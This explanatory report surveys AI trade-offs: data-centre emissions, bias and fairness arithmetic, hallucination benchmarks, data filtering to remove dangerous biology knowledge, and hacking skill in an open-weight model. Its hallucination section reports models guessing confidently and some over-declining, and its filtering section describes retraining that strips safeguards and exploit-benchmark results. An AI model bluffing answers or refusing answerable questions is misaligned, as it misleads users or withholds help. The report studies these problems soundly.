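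Alphabet's electricity caused 15.1 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, based on the average power on its local grids. Counting its clean-power contracts lowers the figure to 2.8 million. The contracts reduced reported emissions by 93% in North America but by only 16% in Asia and the Pacific. For a single prompt, Elsworth and colleagues report 0.03 grams of CO2-equivalent after crediting Google's clean-power purchases, or about 0.09 grams using the grid average they also give.

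A stricter standard requires clean power to be generated in the same hour and region in which the electricity is used. Google aims to meet this standard everywhere by 2030, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"*. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) reports that 65% of Google's data-centre electricity was carbon-free in 2025, down from 66% in 2024. That is well short of the 100% in the annual claim, but it is still most of the power for one of the world's largest fleets of data centres, and Google kept the service running throughout.

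GHG Protocol, which writes the accounting rules that most companies follow, has proposed requiring hourly and local matching, partly because companies currently report using power they could not have consumed. Trellis reported that only 22% of commenters strongly favoured the change. In Insurance Journal's *Apple, Amazon Push Back on Stricter Emissions Reporting Rules* (2026), a manager at the clothing company Patagonia predicts "a chilling effect on investment in renewable energy". The worry has some basis, since a wind farm in a distant region does replace some fossil fuel there, and a company that can no longer claim credit for it may not pay for it. But a company that matches its power use by the year can't tell how much of its own supply is still dirty. The last hours to be cleaned up, such as windless winter evenings, are also likely to be the most expensive.

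### Rebound

When efficiency makes a service cheaper, people tend to use more of it, and the extra use cancels some or all of the saving. Economists call this rebound. Google's electricity use rose 37% in 2025, although the median prompt used a small fraction of the energy it had in early 2024. The IEA says the major model providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier.

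It is hard to say how much of this growth is rebound, since many of the new users would have come anyway. Ordinary chat can't account for much of it. The IEA calculates that if AI text answers replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Heavier uses such as video and agents matter more, and they are affordable partly because computing has become cheaper. So efficiency alone probably won't reduce AI's electricity use.

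But rebound doesn't increase the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour of wind power. Google's emissions from electricity fell 3% while its consumption grew 37%, so by its own accounting each unit became about 29% cleaner. Clean supply has to grow at least as fast as demand, however, and on an hourly count it fell slightly behind. The carbon-free share slipped from 66% to 65%, and because total consumption grew so much, the amount of electricity in the remaining share rose by about 40%. The IEA expects emissions from data centres worldwide to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be only about 2% of all emissions from electricity.

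### Slow grid connections

A developer willing to pay for clean power may still be unable to get it. New wind and solar farms wait for permission to connect to the grid, and so do data centres. Brandt writes that Google's AI construction is "accelerating faster than the grid is decarbonizing", and Amazon's sustainability chief told McDonnell that there isn't enough clean power for now.

Some American developers have responded by planning their own gas-fired generators. The IEA expects such generators to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. Even running at full output all year, they would supply at most a quarter of the electricity the IEA expects data centres to use. The IEA also doubts that building them saves much time. Turbines are in short supply, and a data centre that needs 100 megawatts at all times has to install 130 to 170 to cover breakdowns and swings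 in demand. IEA satellite tracking shows that only about a fifth of the projects have begun clearing land or building.

Operators can make data centres easier to connect to the grid. An AI data centre's power demand can change by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, and batteries smooth out these jumps. Operators can also agree to use less grid power in the few hours when everyone else needs it most. Ember's *Data centres for grids* finds that such flexibility could reduce stress on grids and the need for new investment in them. Using less power slightly reduces the service a data centre can provide, unless its batteries make up the difference. A training run can pause for an hour more easily than a chatbot can. Microsoft is simulating a system that would move AI work between sites according to where clean power is available.

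None of these delays comes from the computing itself, but they determine how much carbon the industry emits in the meantime. A gas turbine that a company installs to avoid a three-year wait for a grid connection may keep running long after the connection arrives.

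## Can bias and false answers be removed without making AI less useful?

Developers can remove much of the bias and many of the false answers from an AI system without making it less useful, and some of the fixes make it more useful. These harms are faults in the product itself, so customers have their own reasons to want them fixed. But "bias" covers several problems that need different treatment. A system may make more mistakes about people who rarely appeared in its training data, or it may judge individuals by stereotypes. It may also wrongly flag members of one group more often because the groups differ in whatever it predicts, and making the model more capable doesn't remove that problem.

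### Systems that work worse for some people

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' programs that identify a person's gender from a photograph of their face. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

Ordinary testing could easily have missed this. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two standard collections of test photographs, and lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. If darker-skinned women are 7% of a collection and a program misclassifies a third of them, those mistakes add only about two percentage points to its overall error rate.

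IBM, Microsoft and Face++, the three companies named in the first audit, released new versions within seven months. When Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*, errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Overall error also fell, by roughly six to eight points, so customers got a better product. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women. Five companies are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that the first three could have fixed the fault earlier if they had looked for it.

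To correct this kind of bias, the companies had to pay for better data and retraining, but they didn't have to make the product less useful to buyers. A more accurate program may also be more useful for surveillance, and making it equally accurate across groups doesn't address that problem.

### Stereotypes and over-correction

Language models learn from text in which most nurses are women and most engineers are men. A model can pick up this association and apply it to an individual, for example by ranking a woman's application for an engineering job below an identical one from a man. Testers can check for this by submitting the same application under a woman's name and a man's name. Developers can also train the model on such pairs and reward it for giving both the same rank. This should not make the rankings less useful to the employer, because a name is not evidence of whether the applicant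 can do the job.

Ren and colleagues found weak correlations between bias tests and capability, which fits the view that developers can reduce bias separately. However, Desai and colleagues found that the usual bias test partly measures reasoning, so current models' low bias scores are less reassuring than they look.

Training a model to treat everyone alike can also go too far. Wang, Phan and colleagues argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that a model sometimes needs to take group differences into account. Compulsory military service in the United States, for instance, applies only to men, so a model that ignores gender could give a woman wrong legal advice. A system that screens insults for a website would also need to recognise that calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one.

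Wang, Phan and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions covering eight such situations and tested ten models on them. They found that awareness of relevant differences is a separate dimension of fairness, and that existing methods of reducing bias may weaken this awareness. A developer who checks only whether answers stay the same when the group changes would count that as an improvement.

The paper separates questions of fact from questions of value, a distinction that affects how much usefulness is lost when developers remove these harms. Questions about military service law have correct answers, so developers can train a model to apply that law and still ignore gender when ranking job applications. People disagree about how much worse one insult is than another, and developers can't settle that by collecting more data. In both cases, developers need to teach the model when a difference is relevant,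 which is harder than teaching it to ignore differences everywhere.

### Unequal errors from unequal base rates

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It reported that the program wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims can be true if the groups have different base rates, meaning that a larger share of one group goes on to reoffend.

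Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the quantities in this dispute are related:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flags. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom it fails to flag. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

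The formula comes from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program flags a fraction (1 − FNR) of those who do. For each correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.8), and it fails to flag 20% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.2). Half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend.

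| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group.

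A court could require a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. The program would then wrongly flag 160 people in group B, and if it still made 160 correct flags in that group, only half of its flags there would be right. If the court instead held group A to 5%, the program could wrongly flag only 25 people in that group. To keep the PPV at 0.8, it could then make only 100 correct flags, so it would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders.

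Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. Among people with a score of 70%, about 70% should reoffend, whichever group they belong to. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who don't. The scores can meet all three conditions only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

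This conflict comes from arithmetic, so it affects a human judge or a paper checklist as much as the most capable AI model. Better predictions narrow the gap. If the program in the example had a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%. But an innocent person in group A would still be four times as likely to be flagged, and nobody can predict crime perfectly. Making the model less capable wouldn't help either, so this harm is neither a separable by-product nor a capability-entangled risk. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more for each decision. A hospital that follows up each flag with a harmless second test might reasonably choose differently from a court that sends people to prison.

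The base rates can also be wrong. Records of reoffending often count arrests, so if the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, they will catch more of its offenders and make its base rate look higher. Better records would reduce that error, but any real difference in base rates would remain.

### Ignorance and guessing

A false answer from a language model usually involves ignorance, guessing or both. Ignorance means the model lacks some fact or skill, and guessing means it gives a definite answer anyway. More capable models are generally less ignorant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered two or three in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, spelled out the word and found one.

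Guessing is a propensity, meaning something a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Replying "I don't know" would have required no knowledge of the date and wouldn't have misled anyone.

Models with the same knowledge can differ greatly in how often they guess. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other subjects, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama declined to answer much more often, so it gave false descriptions of 30% of the subjects, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

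The same is true of much stronger models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, which models must answer from memory. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false.

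Rates differed widely among leading models in October and November 2026. Artificial Analysis reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 imply a rate of about 70%. The table converts four models' scores into approximate results per 100 questions, using data from the first of these reports and the results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test.

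| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4–5 | 37–38 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 70% |

Of the four models, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers and the most wrong ones. Greater knowledge doesn't stop a model from guessing, though four models are too few to show that it encourages guessing. Carbon, the more capable of Google's two Gemini 4 models, guesses more than Argon. But earlier in the year, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the hallucination rate had fallen by 38 percentage points from one Gemini model to the next.

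The rate also depends on the questions. Argon scored 15% on the previous version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and 4% on the new version a month later. The test doesn't allow searching, so a chatbot connected to the web might guess at far fewer questions.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to the two main stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text. It can learn to spell from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model that hasn't seen a particular person's birthday can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It will still produce a date because it imitates its training text, where sentences about birthdays usually end with one.

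The argument also gives a rough minimum for these errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays after this first stage. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample leaves out. When many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

The second stage of training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers often judge their models by tests that discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while declining to answer earns nothing. Developers who choose the version with the highest score will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

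"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer. If the model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model with a probability p of being right then scores an average of p − 3(1 − p) points by answering, which is above zero only when p is above 75%. Setting t to zero removes the penalty, so the same scoring rule also works for questions that call for a best guess.

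Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested this on stronger models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one condition, each model answered a question twice, compared the answers, and declined if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced the number of right answers, which lowered scores on an ordinary accuracy test. When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the method scored higher than plain answering at every penalty level. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, and would have done better by declining every question. The method takes more computation, since the model has to produce two answers and a comparison for each question.

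### What a model loses by declining

Declining a question makes a model less useful only if it would have answered correctly. The loss of usefulness therefore depends on how well the model can predict which questions it would get wrong. Results in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) suggest that the loss can be small. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini declined only 1% of the questions, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, and got 22% right and 26% wrong, which is 65% fewer wrong answers and 8% fewer right ones.

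The drop in guessing between Google's two earlier models came with an even smaller loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis measured their accuracy at 56% and 55%, so the newer one gave one fewer right answer per 100 questions, along with about 16 fewer wrong ones. But these comparisons are between different models. If the newer ones also knew more, their additional right answers would hide some of those lost by declining to answer.

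Reducing guessing to a very low level seems to sacrifice more right answers. Gemini 4 Argon gives about 15 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Claude Opus 5.5, but also about 17 fewer right ones. Part of that difference may come from differences in the models' knowledge. A user choosing between them should prefer Argon if a wrong answer does at least slightly more harm than a right answer does good. This is probably the case for a nurse checking a dose, but someone trying to remember a film title can easily check a wrong guess.

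Some models already decline so often that it limits their usefulness. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about half of the questions. The paper recommends that a model that can't answer at least tell the user where to look.

Developers can train models to decline to answer more often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for admitting uncertainty significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. But *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that each model trained this way has a fixed rate of answering. The nurse and the film fan would need different models. The paper recommends adding a separate program that estimates confidence, so the operator can change the threshold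 for answering.

Better confidence estimates can reduce a model's errors without making it answer fewer questions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate program to decide which of a model's answers to show. On one set of trivia questions, the share answered rose from 20.2% with a simpler confidence filter to 30.9% with the program, while the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set, the program again beat the filter but did worse than declining every question, so the skill doesn't transfer reliably between subjects.

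A model can decline to answer a question and still say something false. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about things that don't exist, checked 64 replies in which the model had declined to answer. Eleven still contained false information, usually about a related subject that the model had brought up to be helpful.

A model can also guess and say how sure it is. Kalai and colleagues contrast a bluff such as "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which is less specific and more likely to be true. A scientist who asks for possible explanations of a strange result wants guesses, and loses little if the model labels them as guesses.

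## Can dangerous knowledge and skills be taken out of a capable model?

Developers can keep a narrow set of dangerous facts out of a model by removing the relevant text before training, with little loss of its other knowledge and abilities. Hacking ability has proved much harder to remove, probably because it relies on skills that any good programmer needs. Users want correct answers, unlike false ones, but a correct account of how a flu virus adapts to mammals might also help someone design a weapon.

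### Unlearning and filtering

The obvious method, called unlearning, is to train a model as usual and then try to remove the dangerous knowledge. In one version, circuit breaking, developers train the finished model a little more so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity but harmless text doesn't. The model then does badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, but much of that knowledge seems to survive. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained such models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the safeguard quickly stopped working. They think training a finished model rarely changes its knowledge deeply enough to prevent recovery.

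Data filtering means removing chosen material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons, and their method had four steps:

1. They took 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology and had a language model list the key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A simple program searched all the training data for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to raise concern, and stayed in.
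3. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, read the flagged documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. Those above a threshold came out.
4. The researchers trained new models from scratch on what was left, and an otherwise identical one on the full data for comparison.

For most of the training data, they skipped the third step and discarded everything the search had flagged, about one document in twelve. They used the classifier only on the data for the last phase of training, and only in one version of the filter, where it kept nearly half of the flagged documents. Running it took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

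The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). O'Brien and colleagues tested them on the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice exam of weapons-related knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the exam, compared with 25% for random guessing, so before testing they dropped the questions that other models could get right from the answer options alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model evaluates each answer without seeing the others.

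On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model in subjects outside biology and on tests of common sense and reading. They also largely resisted being taught the missing knowledge when the researchers retrained them on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times what the safeguards added to finished models had withstood.

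These models are small and weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until they could get about half of the original exam right, so the result may not hold for a model that knows far more.

### Facts the model can look up

A filtered model can still use dangerous facts that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 summaries of biology papers and had another model write a question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for someone with the summary. The filtered models answered well when the summary was in the prompt.

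This may not help a criminal much when a single passage contains the answer, as it did in the experiment. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right page through a search engine could simply read it. But a more capable model might combine forty papers and work out which of their methods fit together, which would save far more effort than looking up a single fact. Some developers might even want a model that can use supplied facts, since they could give the missing material only to trusted users.

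Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail these questions even when they were given the summary. The combination was stronger than either method alone, but none of the defences worked against retraining and supplied text together.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, because a wrong belief might be harder to correct than missing knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the risky documents with errors and added these to the last phase of training. This worked no better than filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biology-related text taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

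### Filtering single words

Dropping whole documents wastes useful training data. An article about greenhouses may mention *E. coli* in one sentence, and a document filter must either drop the whole article or keep that sentence. Keeping it can matter because models learn from fragments. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was trained on English text but picked up some basic French, apparently from short French phrases quoted in articles.

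In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford instead removed single tokens from the training data. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to remove medical knowledge and keep biology, much as a real filter might have to remove weapons research and keep ordinary virology.

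To get examples of medical words in context, they first found about 600 internal features of a larger model that became active on medical text. They counted a word as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, along with any neighbouring words that activated at least one. They then trained a small classifier on these examples to label the whole training set. The classifier looks at the words on both sides, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. In the strictest version, they replaced every medical token with a placeholder.

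Rathi and Radford measured the slowdown in learning by testing how well each filtered model predicted medical text, then estimating how much computation an ordinary model would need to do equally well. To match the largest filtered model, an ordinary model would need about 1/7,000 as much computation, which is a 7,000-fold slowdown. Filtering whole documents slowed learning about 30-fold. The effect grew with model size because ordinary models learned more medicine as they got bigger, while filtered ones learned comparatively little.

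Prediction improves slowly as computation increases, so even moderately worse prediction can correspond to an enormous difference in computation. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore doesn't mean that the model had a 7,000th of the medical knowledge. The exam results are easier to interpret. On two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their free-text answers were mostly useless, and in one, the model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

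### Filtering viral proteins

Protein language models learn from proteins instead of sentences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model learns by filling in missing amino acids in a large collection of known chains. A drug designer can use such a model to predict what a mutation will do, and so could someone who wanted to make a virus more dangerous. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins.

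The filtered models performed about as well as unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins. Larger models are generally better at predicting mutations, and the filtered models kept 99% of that improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% for viral ones, though the plausible range for the viral figure is wide, from 13% to 60%. The largest filtered model was also slightly better than the unfiltered one at predicting which parts of a folded non-viral protein touch.

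Most of the damage to viral predictions was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions of mutations in the flu family barely changed. The unfiltered models had been best at filling in retroviral proteins, so performance there had the most room to fall. A developer who looked only at the average could think the filter covered flu as well.

Maiwald and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. This restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing time cost less than $80 even for the largest model. They estimate that a retraining run on the scale of those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50.

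So computing costs are hardly an obstacle, but data could be. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, even though they are fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material, which would probably be harder to assemble. By contrast, most viral protein sequences are already public. A filter is likely to last longer when the missing information is secret, scattered or known only to specialists.

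It is also unclear how well filtering would hold up in much larger models. Rathi and Radford found that bigger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. The two teams used different kinds of data and different amounts of training, either of which might explain the disagreement. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many parameters as any in these three studies.

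### The loss to neighbouring fields

In each of the experiments, filtering out one subject did not hurt the models' performance in distant subjects, but it is more likely to hurt neighbouring ones. Rathi and Radford's word-by-word filter for medicine slightly lowered the models' scores in biology, but not in the other sciences or the humanities. They also varied the filter's strictness, removing between 3% and half of all tokens. Stricter filters kept more medical knowledge out of the models but made them worse at everything else.

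*DETER* (2026) explains that text that teaches an unwanted subject also teaches wanted ones, so filtering out more of it removes more knowledge of both. The paper proposes alternating ordinary training with steps that suppress the unwanted subject, so developers don't have to rely entirely on selecting the training text beforehand.

A narrow filter can sometimes achieve much of the effect of a broad one. For one of Maiwald and colleagues' mid-sized models, leaving out only the proteins of viruses that infect humans removed 0.11% of the training data. Leaving out all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 42 times as much data, but worsened the model's predictions of viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. The narrower filters also worsened predictions mostly for the virus families they removed.

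Filters also make mistakes. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their own labels on about 11% of tokens, and the filter quickly became less effective when they deliberately added more errors. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by setting it to remove anything doubtful, but this also removes harmless text.

A filter for biological weapons would make a model less useful to people such as virologists and vaccine developers. One WMDP question is about which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells, which anyone developing a gene therapy needs to know. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in abilities unrelated to what they filtered out, but that doesn't show how much a gene therapist would lose.

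### Why filtering may not work on tendencies

Filtering has been less successful against toxicity, such as insults and abuse. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. After ordinary safety training, these models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. The projects' researchers suggested that a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues retested models from one project and found that the filtered ones weren't consistently harder to retrain to behave harmfully either.

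That explanation doesn't fit the models that learned no biothreat material, which did become safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts but not for propensities. Precise facts come from a small number of documents, and a model that hasn't read those documents can't easily work the facts out. For example, it can't deduce which mutations turned up in a particular flu experiment. But it can compose an insult from ordinary words, and it will have come across rudeness in novels, comment threads and court transcripts.

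One of Rathi and Radford's experiments supports this. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with the strictest word-by-word filter refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't start refusing ordinary questions. The model that had lost whole documents did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. They think the word-filtered model did well because medical words are unfamiliar to it, so they are easy to pick out. A toxic sentence consists mostly of familiar words, so a model that has seen little toxicity may not recognise it.

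The idea is still a hypothesis based on a few small models. Rathi and Radford expect that filtering could also influence some tendencies, for example if developers removed stories about AI systems that turn against people. The division into facts and tendencies leaves out skills. Hacking uses facts, such as the details of a known flaw, but a hacker also has to read unfamiliar code, test ideas and keep going after failures.

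### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to reduce this skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. Maier (2026) describes the attempt in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the amount of later training grew. It traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and the training rewards its successes. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

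It then used its own test to compare the released model with a version trained with the security material left in. Each task concerns a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The model passes a task if it can use the flaw to run code of its choice within three attempts. The version trained with the security material passed 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model passed 81%. By this measure, removing the material cut harm by (90.5 − 81) ÷ 90.5, or about 10%.

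The effect of leaving out the security material looks even smaller when the previous model, Kimi K3, is the baseline. K3 scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the new training added 57 percentage points with the security material and 48 without it.

It is harder to tell how much usefulness the model lost through the removal. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. So the removal can't have seriously damaged the model's coding. But measuring the loss would also require the coding score of the version that kept the security material, and Maier's detailed account gives that version's score only for exploits.

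### Why so much of the skill remained

Moonshot traced the hacking skill to security material, but its own comparison suggests that most of the improvement came from elsewhere. General coding is the most likely source. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, guess what goes wrong, run a test, interpret the error message and try again, which are mostly the same steps an engineer takes to fix a crash.

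Outside test results fit this explanation. The table shows Artificial Analysis scores reported by Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA (work in business software) | 58% | 73% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index (software security) | 41% | 64% |
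| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |

Both security scores rose steeply even though Moonshot had removed security material. Scores for long computer tasks also rose, while scores for expert questions and physics hardly changed. This suggests that a developer who builds a better coding agent should expect it to be better at hacking too, unless somebody finds a more effective way to prevent this. It doesn't prove that hacking and coding are inseparable, because Moonshot trained the model on hundreds of kinds of task at once and many scores could have risen for separate reasons.

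*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, provides similar evidence from the earlier K3. It compares K3 with GLM-5.2, an older open-weight model. GLM-5.2 often completed the first stages of an attack but solved none of the challenges in one set. K3 did better because it kept track of where it was in the attack, read the output of its tools correctly and recovered when an approach failed. These skills would help just as much with moving a company's database to a new server. K3 still had no confirmed successes on a harder set of challenges.

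The high score has other possible explanations that leave more room for separating dangerous skills from general capability. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so the newer model presumably kept much of what K3 had learned about security. In the filtering experiments in biology and medicine, by contrast, researchers trained every model from scratch. A model trained without any text about security might be much worse at hacking, but to find out, Moonshot would have to retrain a model of nearly three trillion parameters from scratch.

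Even then, someone would have to decide what counts as security material. Fixing a bug that lets a program write outside its own memory is routine maintenance, but the fix also shows how attacks work. Code is full of such changes, and a model that never saw them would probably be worse at finding bugs. Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier removes text that is *about* a subject, which may not be the text that teaches the ability. They warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the classifier misses.

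The size of the measured reduction also depends on how Moonshot scored the test. A model that gets three attempts at each task can fail more often on each attempt and still pass most tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the two results would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%, a cut of roughly a fifth. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these rates are only illustrative, but the test may understate how much skill the model lost because the scores are so close to 100%.

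Moonshot designed and ran the test itself, and rankings can change from one test to another. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash passed 85.7% of the tasks, more than K3.1 Pro's 81%. On Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, K3.1 Pro leads a version of the same DeepSeek model by 64% to 57%. CAISI, an American government body that evaluates AI models, scored the older K3 at 32% on an exploit test called ExploitBench. That is close to Moonshot's figure for K3, but the tests are different, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

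### The same skill in attack and defence

Defenders need much of the skill that Moonshot tried to remove. A security team has to find flaws and often has to show that an attacker could use them, because a large program may have hundreds of reported bugs and engineers want to fix the dangerous ones first. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

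Some hacking skills are less useful to defenders. A team can usually repair a flaw without building an attack that gets past every protection, and few teams need software that spreads through other people's networks. Export controls that China proposed in October 2026 make a similar distinction. According to AsiaOne, the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware, but only restrict tools that help find vulnerabilities. A developer could try to remove only the skills that mainly help attackers. However, Moonshot's test requires working exploits, so it measures skills that are mostly useful to attackers, and the released model still passed four-fifths of the tasks.

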